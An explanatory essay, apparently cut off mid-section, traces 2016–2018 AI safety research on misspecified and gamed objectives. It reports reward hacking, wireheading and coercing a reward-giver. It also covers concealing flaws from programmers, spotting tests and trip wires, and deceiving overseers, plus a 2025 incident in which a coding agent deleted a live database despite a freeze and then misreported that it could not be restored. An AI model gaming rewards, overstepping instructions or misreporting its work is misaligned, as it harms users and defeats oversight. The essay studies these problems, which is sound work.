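# Misspecified and gamed objectives as the main AI threat model, 2016 to 2018

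## Reward functions and the later labels "outer" and "inner"

Between 2016 and 2018, most technical writing on AI safety treated the objective as the source of danger. The objective is the formal goal that people give a machine-learning system and that training pushes the system to achieve. On this view, a harmful system is usually one that does very well at a badly described task. The objective might omit something people care about, or the system might satisfy it literally while defeating its purpose. People might also know exactly what they want but find it impractical to check often enough whether they are getting it.

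The period opens with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, six researchers from Google Brain (Google's deep-learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. It closes with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in which a group from DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, proposed that systems should learn their objectives from people's feedback. Much of the theory in this period came from Berkeley researchers around the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and some came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worried about smarter-than-human AI long before deep learning took off. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI assumed in its machine-learning agenda that future systems would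 look like more powerful versions of present ones. This gave MIRI some common ground with the laboratories. The field was small, and in 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) an "emerging field".

### A robot vacuum and its reward

Nearly all of this work used the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. OpenAI's 2018 primer, *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, explains the standard vocabulary.

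Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a one-room flat. At each step the world is in some *state*, which here is either a dirty floor or a clean one. The robot then takes an *action*, which can be running the suction, emptying its bag onto the floor, or waiting. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action, a *reward function* written by a person returns a number. In this example, the designer awards one point whenever the robot sucks up dirt, and the robot runs for ten steps, starting with a dirty floor.

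One available policy is to suck when the floor is dirty and wait when it is clean. That earns one point in total. Another is to suck when the floor is dirty and empty the bag when it is clean, which earns a point on every odd-numbered step, five in all. Training tries out actions, records what they earn and shifts the policy toward whatever earns more. So if training goes well, it ends at the second policy, and the robot spends its days dumping and re-cleaning the same dirt. (The example is an old one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, takes it from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook; the point counts here are only an illustration.)

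In symbols, a sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, τ, and its *return* R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

Where a task has no fixed end, designers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. Later rewards then count for less, and the sum stays finite. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the tidy policy is still worth 1, and the dumping policy is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. Both the world and the policy may involve chance, so the quantity that matters is the expected return J(π), the average of R(τ) over the trajectories that a policy π produces. The whole problem is then to find

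π* = arg max J(π),

the policy whose expected return is highest. Clean floors appear nowhere in that formula. Whatever the designer had in mind enters the calculation through the rewards or it doesn't enter at all.

The terms state, action, reward and policy, which researchers in this period applied to robots and games, are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) applies them to language models that learn from human feedback and to reasoning models.

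### Intent, reward and behavior

The designer of the vacuum can repair this mistake by giving a point for every step that ends with a clean floor. The tidy policy then earns ten points and the dumping policy earns five. But the example contains three things that are easy to confuse: the *true objective* (what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down), the reward function, and the behavior that training produces. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws the same distinction with a robot that has to move a mug. People want the mug to arrive reasonably soon, with nothing broken. They give the system a mathematical expression that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for leaving the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behavior may match neither what people want nor what the expression rewards.

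The vacuum dumps dirt because of a gap between the true objective and the reward, called *reward misspecification*. This gap usually arises because the designer has to use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the thing that matters. "Dirt sucked up" is a fine proxy for cleanliness until the robot can make more dirt. Amodei and colleagues supplied a useful test, under which an objective is wrong if maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The vacuum's objective fails this test, since a better learner would only find the dumping trick sooner. Outside toy examples, Leike and colleagues pointed to BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, as a poor proxy for quality that yields degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly.

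Suppose the repaired reward, a point for each step that ends with a clean floor, captures what the owner wants, but dust only ever settled on a brown rug in the flat where the robot trained. The policies "drive to the dust and suck" and "drive to the rug and suck" earn the same reward there, so the training totals don't favor either one. In a second flat, the dust settles in the hallway. If training happened to produce the rug policy, the robot will keep cleaning the already clean rug and leave the dust in the hallway.

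The reward function did not cause the rug scrubbing, since it would give the robot nothing in the new flat, where the floor never gets clean. In practice, you can tell the two failures apart by checking how much reward the bad behavior earns. Dumping dirt earned the highest possible score under the first reward function, while scrubbing the rug earns zero under the second.

Leike and colleagues called this other gap, between the reward and the behavior, the *reward-result gap*. They defined it as the difference between the reward function the agent trains on and the one it seems to be optimizing. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the second by finding a reward function that would explain the agent's behavior. They listed many ordinary causes of the gap: rewards may come too rarely to learn from, badly chosen settings may stall training, the agent may explore too little, conditions may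 change, or an adversary may feed the agent misleading inputs. Even when the reward function is correct, the agent may never find the behavior that earns the reward.

The separation isn't perfectly clean, though. The same paper notes that a designer may need to adjust the reward to compensate for an agent's weaknesses, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe states. A reward function adjusted this way may train the agent well, but it no longer purely describes what people want.

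### Names that came later

Many readers will know something like these two gaps as the problems of "outer" and "inner" alignment. Those names come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI-supported paper that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published in June 2019, about seven months after the DeepMind proposal.

*Outer alignment*, in that paper, is the problem of closing the gap between the objective that training optimizes and the goal the programmers intended. *Inner alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between that training objective and the goal of a trained model that has itself become an optimizer. The first gap is called outer because it lies between the system and the humans outside it, and the second is called inner because it lies within the machine-learning system.

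The second definition applies only to an "optimizer", a condition people often leave out. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Two robots could both scrub the clean rug, one because a reflex turns its wheels toward anything brown, and the other because it plans routes and ranks them by how much rug they cover. They may look identical from the outside, but only the planner has an inner alignment problem in the 2019 sense, because only the planner has a goal that could be the wrong one. The reflex robot has learned a rule that doesn't carry over to the new flat. Inner misalignment is therefore one kind of reward-result gap, and the 2019 paper introduces it that way, citing Leike and colleagues.

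The labels caught on quickly, but their meanings later shifted. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) used them as headings for evaluating ways to train safe systems. By November 2025, Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, was defining them differently. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure models don't generalize in misaligned ways. Under these later definitions, the robot with the brown reflex would arguably count as an inner failure after all.

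In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poor design of a machine-learning system, and about having the "wrong objective function". Researchers at Berkeley used the phrase *value alignment*. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines this as ensuring that robots optimize for what people want, and in the same sentence restates it as a match between the robot's objective and the user's. The definition includes only these two objectives. The robot's objective is whatever people gave it or it inferred from them, and the definition doesn't cover the possibility that training might install a different one.

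"Outer alignment" therefore fits the period fairly well, as a new name for getting the objective right, but "inner alignment" does not. The nearest thing in Amodei and colleagues is a group of accidents in which the formal objective is correct but the system acts on too little data, poor data or too simple a model. These accidents result from mistaken beliefs and too little caution, not from the system having a goal of its own. A few people had been discussing learned optimizers under the name "optimization daemons", as the 2019 paper acknowledges, but that discussion was mostly separate from the work on rewards. Reading the inner problem into every 2016 remark about generalization makes the period look more foresighted than it was.

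### Midas, Wiener and the video games

The idea of a wish granted literally is ancient. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. In the retelling by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, food and drink then turn to metal in his hands. Safety researchers used this story so often that it became something like the field's standard illustration. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* puts it next to the vacuum that dumps its dirt.

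The forerunner they quoted most was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed existing checkers programs that could learn to beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He then considered a machine that learns nuclear strategy. It could not learn from real wars, so it would have to practice on war games. If the rules for winning the game failed to match what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener was describing reward misspecification decades before anyone trained a deep network on a game score. The same article gives a milder example, in which a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock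 of unsold bottles.

Wiener advised people to make certain that the goal they build into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and too irrevocable. If someone can switch the machine off in time, a wrong purpose is a nuisance rather than the danger Wiener described.

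Russell gave the Midas story a more mathematical form in November 2014, in a text reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Suppose a system optimizes a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. In the flat example, suppose the reward counts dust and ignores noise. If a louder motor lifts even slightly more dust, the best policy runs the motor as loud as it will go, even at night. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, had used this kind of reasoning to describe scenarios that end in human extinction. Amodei and colleagues deliberately set such extreme scenarios aside because they thought these invited speculation and weren't needed for a productive discussion of accidents.

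By 2016, learning agents had become good enough to experiment on. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to represent the policy or to estimate returns, had produced programs that played Atari video games from raw pixels, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. This explains why so many of the period's examples are games and simulated robots. Leike and colleagues pointed out that an Atari game comes with a score and a board game has a winner, whereas answering email or running a business comes with no reward function. Games also made misspecification easy to see, because anyone watching can tell whether a boat is racing or just collecting points.

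AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of one game in that match, turned the game, though no human expert would have recommended it. An agent that exploits a bug in its simulator to gain points is doing something formally very similar, because it has also found a high-scoring action that nobody expected. The move is brilliant and the exploit is a failure only because of what the people involved intended, and the score leaves those intentions out.

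The same choice of test bed limits what the experiments can prove. If an agent misbehaves in a simulator, someone can stop the program and restart it, so Wiener's second condition is not met. Demonstrations with games showed convincingly that capable learners exploit bad objectives. For the time being, researchers had to rely on argument to judge how much harm would follow outside the simulator.

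## The accident-risk research agendas of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, released in June 2016, was meant to turn a vague public worry into something people could test. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is half literature review and half research agenda. It describes five problems, suggests possible remedies for each, and proposes small experiments to start with.

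Amodei and colleagues define an accident by reference to what the designer intended, even if only informally. Their definition excludes cases where a thief uses a working system to rob a bank, or where a company's product does exactly what the company wanted at someone else's expense. The paper leaves such cases to research on security, privacy, fairness and policy.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective. Or the designer may know the right one, or at least have a way of checking it, such as asking a person, but checking often is impractical. Or the objective may be right, but the system may still learn poorly. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems.

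| Where the design went wrong | Problem | What the office robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Right objective, too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
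| Right objective, poor learning | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Right objective, poor learning | Distributional shift | Use office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The categories overlap a little. When the real objective is impractical to check, a designer has to train on a substitute that is easier to check, which is then a wrong objective.

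Amodei and colleagues saw reason to worry about accidents in 2016 because reinforcement learning was showing more promise, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recognizer's mistake produces a bad transcript for a person to read, while a system that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it.

### The vase and the impact penalty

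Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the designer rewards only the delivery, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the room also has walls, sockets and many other things that nobody thought to list. Even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify a major disruption to these, as with the variables missing from the objective in Russell's argument.

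Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general remedy, because side effects look alike across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. The obvious idea is to charge the robot for changing things:

score = task reward − λ · d(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the room's initial state, sₜ is its current state, d is some measure of the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

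Suppose the delivery is worth 10 points by the long way round and 11 through the vase, and d counts the objects that differ from how they started. The careful route changes only the box and scores 10 − λ. The destructive route changes the box and the vase and scores 11 − 2λ. Any λ above 1 protects the vase, but with λ above 10 the robot does best by leaving the box where it is, because delivering it also counts as a change.

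If λ is 2, the careful robot scores 8. If a colleague then comes in and takes her coat, two objects differ from the start and the score drops to 6. A robot that blocks the doorway until she gives up avoids that drop, so it comes out ahead if the delay loses it less than 2 points. The penalty doesn't distinguish the robot's changes from anyone else's, so the agent gains by keeping everything in the room as it was, even if that means obstructing people.

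A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. In that imagined room the colleague has also taken her coat, so the robot loses no points when she leaves and scores 8. If it blocks the door, the coat is in the real room but not in the imagined one, and the robot scores 6, so it now does better by letting her leave.

But someone has to define "passive". A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of harm. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting instead from a policy already known to be safe, if not very good, and improving on it. The distance measure is no easier to define. Depending on how the designer represents the state, a spinning fan is either constant or always changing.

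A month later, MIRI published its own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which described another flaw in the passive comparison. Its example is a system that has to build someone a house with little impact. Living in the house may change the owner's career and the local economy, which counts as impact, so the system can improve its score by building the house and then keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal. This would remove the system's reason to keep the owner out, but it would also exempt the later collapse of a badly designed house.

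Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus of γⁿ for each possible future task it could still complete, where n is the number of further steps the task would take and γ is again between 0 and 1. Once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer complete a task that needs it, so the bonus for that task falls to zero.

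On its own, this bonus would reward the agent for snatching food from a person who is about to eat it, because eating the food also makes some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore capped the bonus at what a passive policy would have left available. In a world without chance, the agent gets the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where m is the number of steps the task would take from the passive world. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, γᵐ is zero and grabbing the food earns no bonus. They proved that in such worlds the capped bonus never rewards interference, and in small grid-shaped test worlds their agent avoided both interference and side effects. A rival method that penalizes irreversible actions did worse when the task required one, because it penalizes breaking an egg for an omelet as much as setting the kitchen on fire. But Krakovna and colleagues assumed the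 passive policy was given, which left open the 2016 question of what counts as passive.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing influence itself. For example, a cleaning robot should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. An existing measure of influence, called *empowerment*, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state. Roughly, it is the number of bits an observer could learn about the agent's choices by looking at the world afterward. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had the key.

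Penalizing empowerment is a problem because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, which has little to do with how much is at stake. A button that cuts the power to a million homes offers two choices, so it gives an agent at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. A robot that could arrange the pens on a desk in 1,024 distinguishable ways would have 10 bits, so its penalty would be ten times larger. Empowerment also reaches its maximum if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does. And an agent can lower its empowerment by smashing a vase today, because that removes the option of smashing it tomorrow.

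### Six sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking differs from the vase example, in which the damage was incidental to the robot's task. Here the agent finds an easy way to satisfy the objective that defeats the objective's purpose. In one of the paper's older examples, an evolutionary algorithm that had to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

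Amodei and colleagues thought that hacks like this one, found in so many different fields, pointed to general causes rather than one designer's mistake. They described six such causes.

Often the agent can only partly observe the goal. The designer of a cleaning robot wants a clean office, but the reward has to depend on what the robot's camera picks up, and a robot that shuts off its camera detects no mess. In theory, some reward function over the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice.

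*Complicated systems* are prone to ordinary software bugs. As an agent and its available strategies become more complex, it becomes more likely that some sequence of actions will break the scoring. For example, players of Super Mario have found ways to run arbitrary code from inside the game.

*Abstract rewards* depend on concepts like tidiness, which designers may have to capture with a neural network. Such networks can produce very wrong outputs on unusual inputs, and an agent seeking high scores has an incentive to find those inputs.

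Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. For example, an office manager might notice that a cleaning robot normally cleans more when it uses more bleach. If the manager then rewards the robot for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Later researchers split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms.

*Feedback loops* are a special case of this in which the measure amplifies itself. If an advertising system displays popular ads in larger type, the larger type brings more clicks, so a small early burst of popularity can make an ad permanently dominant.

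The last cause is *environmental embedding*. Textbooks treat reward as coming from the environment, but some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware and assign itself a high reward, which researchers call *wireheading*. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

By 2016, some of these causes were much better documented than others. Learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent became another example later that year. Tampering with the reward hardware had been studied mostly in theory and in model environments. Amodei and colleagues also conceded that engineers could often fix a hack in the relatively simple systems of the time without much harm. For example, an advertising company with a broken feedback loop would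 lose some revenue and replace the system.

### Do the remedies work?

The paper offers ten remedies for reward hacking, which it describes as preliminary. Most of them address only some of the causes.

Careful engineering is the most conventional remedy. Formal verification and thorough testing can remove some bugs, and a sandbox can separate the agent from its reward signal. These measures don't stop a robot rewarded for using bleach from pouring it down the drain, because the code that measures bleach consumption works correctly. Capping the reward prevents the agent from chasing huge, improbable payoffs, but the bleach robot can still pour out enough to reach the cap. A cap also doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, because that robot collects only the normal reward for a clean room.

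Using several rewards at once is more promising. Suppose the designer measures how clean the floor looks to the camera and how much dirt is in the bag, then scores the robot by the lower of the two. Blocking its camera improves only the camera score, and collecting the same dirt twice improves only the bag score, but the robot can do both. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that some bad behavior may affect all the rewards together.

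Another option is to train the reward function in advance and freeze it, which prevents the agent from influencing the function's development. However, nobody can then improve the function or correct its mistakes.

To prevent an agent from tampering with its reward function, Amodei and colleagues suggested rewarding it according to the future it predicts. The original function can't penalize the agent after being replaced, but it can give a low score to the agent's plan to replace it. They compared this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. The defense depends on the agent's model of the world representing the tampering as tampering.

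"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed making the reward function an adversarial agent, which would look for situations that the agent being trained rates highly and a person rates poorly. This could catch a cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain to earn reward, since a person would object to that. But the checking agent must be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks, and developers would have to make it safe too.

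*Adversarial blinding* would train the agent so that it cannot represent how its reward is generated. *Trip wires* are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and the system shuts down if the agent exploits one. At best, trip wires only detect the problem. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and misbehave somewhere less obvious.

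### When checking costs too much

*Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that people can evaluate, but not often. In the paper's example, the objective is how happy a user would be with the cleaning after looking at the result in detail for a few hours. Training may take thousands of attempts, and a user can't spend hours inspecting each one.

Amodei and colleagues framed this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes (an episode is one complete attempt), but its performance counts on all of them. Learning only from the episodes with a visible reward is crude and very slow. The aim is to use the other episodes as well, and to learn almost as fast as if someone had scored every episode.

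One way is to train a second model to predict the reward and use its predictions where the reward is missing, giving less weight to uncertain ones. The agent can also learn to replace detailed inspections with progressively easier checks. It might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches the result of a detailed inspection, and then that a check for visible dirt usually matches that answer. It also has to learn when each check is unreliable. Dirt under the rug, for example, would pass the visible-dirt check but fail the inspection. Amodei and colleagues thought an agent in this setting might even have an incentive to be transparent, since hiding a mess would make an easy check it needs less reliable.

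That hope depends on the inspections catching the trick. Suppose the robot hides dirt in 5 percent of its episodes, and a person inspects ten episodes at random. The chance that none of the ten includes hidden dirt is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In that case, the reward predictor learns nothing about dirt hidden under rugs. This is a good reason to prefer the version of the problem that Amodei and colleagues found most interesting, in which the agent requests feedback on the episodes where it would be most useful. As a first experiment, they proposed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of episodes.

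"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered a hierarchy in which a top-level agent sets large goals and rewards lower-level agents for completing parts of them. The top-level agent can then learn from rare rewards, because it creates frequent ones for the lower-level agents. In a footnote, the paper raised the possibility that the lower-level agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve those of humans.

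All of this assumes that a labor-intensive inspection gives the right answer. MIRI's *informed oversight* problem does without that assumption, since it concerns a system that may deceive its overseer even when feedback is easy to provide.

Outside the laboratory, developers use proxies when they can't use the real objective. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM developed with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they trained the system on treatment guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help in the clinic, and the program closed before any physician trusted it with patients. The case is a fair example of a poor proxy for an objective that is hard to evaluate, although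 a better learning algorithm would not have given the developers access to the records.

### Breaking things while learning

An agent must try new things to discover better behavior, but some experiments can't be undone. *Safe exploration* was probably the most studied of the five problems before 2016. Engineers often program robot helicopters with a rule that overrides the agent and makes the helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when designers can list the dangers in advance, which is much harder for an agent that runs a power grid.

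The paper's general suggestions are to do more learning in simulation or from human demonstrations, and to let the agent experiment only where it can recover. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try odd maneuvers because there is time to rescue it. The designer can also have a person approve risky actions, but a learning agent may try too many things, or act too quickly, for anyone to keep up, which is again the problem of oversight taking too much human time.

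*Distributional shift* occurs when a system encounters situations unlike its training data, and the main concern is that it will remain confident in them. In an interview introduced by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei cited the notorious case of Google's photo software labeling people of color as gorillas. He partly blamed the training data, and said the program should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been careful about assigning a label.

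A standard statistical correction is to reweight the training examples. If p₀(x) is how often an input x occurs in training and p*(x) is how often it occurs in use, each example gets the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 10 percent of a speech system's training recordings are noisy, but half of the audio it receives in use is. Each noisy recording then counts five times. If only one training recording in a thousand is noisy, each counts 500 times, and a handful of recordings determine the result. The method also assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct outputs is the same in training and in use. Testing this requires labeled data from the new setting, which is usually missing. Amodei and colleagues disliked relying on an assumption that can't be tested without such data, because the system can fail silently.

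### MIRI's eight problems

MIRI announced its agenda in a July blog post, *New paper* (2016), and promised to spend about half of its research time on it. The other half stayed with an older program on the theory of reliable reasoning. Taylor and colleagues divided their subject into specifying the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. The post also matched topics between the two agendas, though some of the matches were only rough.

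| MIRI's topic | What it asks of a system | Nearest of the five concrete problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when training data leave a case undecided, and ask | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Copy how people do difficult tasks | None |
| Informed oversight | Act in ways that an overseer can judge accurately | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue states of the world instead of sensor readings | Reward hacking |
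| Conservative concepts | Leave strange edge cases out of a learned concept | None |
| Impact measures | Reach the goal with few side effects | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | Stop when the goal is pretty well achieved | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no default incentive to deceive people or compete for resources | None |

None of MIRI's eight topics corresponds to safe exploration. Otherwise, MIRI's agenda overlaps heavily with *Concrete Problems*, and Paul Christiano contributed to both. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and inspired several of MIRI's topics.

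MIRI illustrated two of its own research problems with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume they aren't, because wrongly ruling out a food is safer than wrongly including one.

*Mild optimization* is the most distinctive item on the list. Telling a system to settle for "good enough" doesn't necessarily restrain it. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent certainty may choose the first plan that qualifies, even if that plan is to make as many paper clips as physically possible. Jessica Taylor had proposed a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1 percent of actions. Each action is then at most a hundred times as likely as it would be under a random choice from the full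 set, so the expected hidden harm can rise at most a hundredfold. The difficulty is finding a set of actions in which a random choice is so safe that a hundredfold increase in expected harm is acceptable, and the top 1 percent still accomplishes the task.

The agendas disagree most sharply over how capable a system to plan for. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed. For the long term, they rejected methods that depend on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think of a certain strategy. That standard rules out adversarial blinding and any trip wire that works only until the agent notices it.

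They were this strict because programmers who discover a flaw in the objective will want to repair it, and a system that can represent this fact will usually do better by its current objective if it conceals the flaw. If so, a good test result may show only that the system can recognize a test.

Taylor and colleagues also asked for guarantees that would look extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. One existing framework, "Knows What It Knows" learning, comes close. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. But the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and efficient methods existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, far simpler than neural networks.

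### Critics from both directions

Amodei and colleagues had left superintelligence out to avoid needless speculation. In Conn's interview, Amodei called his difference with long-term researchers "more tactical". He wanted to propose a problem, test whether real systems had it, and revise the idea. He also thought the extreme scenarios came from these same problems occurring in a system more powerful than people. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) records a similar view from the following summer, that the most valuable safety research also helps with current problems.

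This worked very well as diplomacy. Amodei reported that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term AI worries, had called them "the right people asking the right questions". The argument about extreme risk continued, however. In a published exchange with Etzioni that autumn, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued that the danger comes from deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with unpredictable and perhaps irreversible results. Irreversible results would be a problem for Amodei's tactic, because people can learn by trial and revision only if they survive the trials.

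Taylor and colleagues were friendlier and called both kinds of research valuable, but their standard implies a real objection, which is that a remedy can pass its tests on a weak agent simply because the agent is weak. Amodei was betting that lessons from weak agents would carry over to stronger ones. That was reasonable in 2016, when there were no stronger agents to test, but the early experiments could not show whether it was right.

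Other critics thought the paper focused too narrowly on the machine. Raji and Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, compared its categories with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while collecting driving data. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", though the crash also looks like a textbook case of unsafe exploration. Uber's managers could review how the drivers behaved but rarely did. Better exploration methods might have helped the car, but they would not have changed how the managers supervised the drivers.

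Raji and Dobbe also raised the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over exposed private records. They objected that a designer can knowingly accept harm to other people. This is true, but Amodei and colleagues had already set privacy and conflicts of interest aside, so the objection is more a complaint about what safety researchers chose to study than a refutation of the paper's categories. The Uber case is stronger evidence against the categories, because it was an accident by the paper's own definition and sorting it into them still missed the main cause.

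*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), by Williams and Yampolskiy, takes this further with *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. On Perrow's account, a system with complex interactions and tightly linked parts will eventually have an accident that its operators can't understand as it unfolds. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore looked at the properties of the whole system around the AI, since asking which design step went wrong may be the wrong question.

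Krueger (2023) objected even to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger accepted that it had been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems*, where it helped show that misuse isn't the only danger. But Krueger found it misleading as a general framework, because it draws attention away from the competitive pressures that push developers to be less careful, and because "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for disasters that the people who switched the system on did not want. Both replies seem right about ordinary English, but neither answers Krueger's point about competitive pressure.

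### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but by his account the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Deleting the records was no part of building the application, so the incident resembles the vase example. But the 2016 problem concerned things a designer forgets to mention, whereas Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, and the company began separating the databases that its agents develop on from the live ones. Helicopter engineers were already using hard-coded barriers of this kind in 2016, but such barriers protect only the things their designers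 think to include.

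## Judging an agent that knows more than its overseer, 2016 to 2018

Many of the 2016 remedies rely on a person who can look at what a system did and score it. That works well enough for a clean floor but less well for a novel, which the system may have copied from a book the person has never seen. *Informed oversight* is the problem of rewarding an agent correctly when it may know relevant things that its overseer doesn't. Paul Christiano posed this problem, an item on MIRI's agenda, in 2016.

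### What the overseer pays for

Christiano's version has two agents, A and B. A produces an output y, which might be a story, a plan or a string of digits. The overseer B looks at y and gives A a reward, B(y). B wants A to do as well as it can on U(y), a measure of how good the output really is, but training pushes A only toward a high B(y).

B doesn't have to be right every time for this to work. Write E_A for an average taken in light of everything A knows, and suppose that for every output A might produce,

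E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)].

B may overrate some outputs and underrate others, but A can't predict which. The output that maximizes the left side therefore also maximizes the right side, so A serves B's real goal by maximizing the reward. Christiano called such a B(y) an *efficient* estimate relative to A.

If B's scores for two original stories may each be off by two points, in a direction A can't foresee, A still does best by submitting the better story. But suppose A also has a third story, which it knows is copied and therefore worth 0, and which B will score at 9. The equation fails for that story, and A earns the most by submitting it.

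The problem remains even if B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that never occurred to B.

### Outputs that are hard to judge

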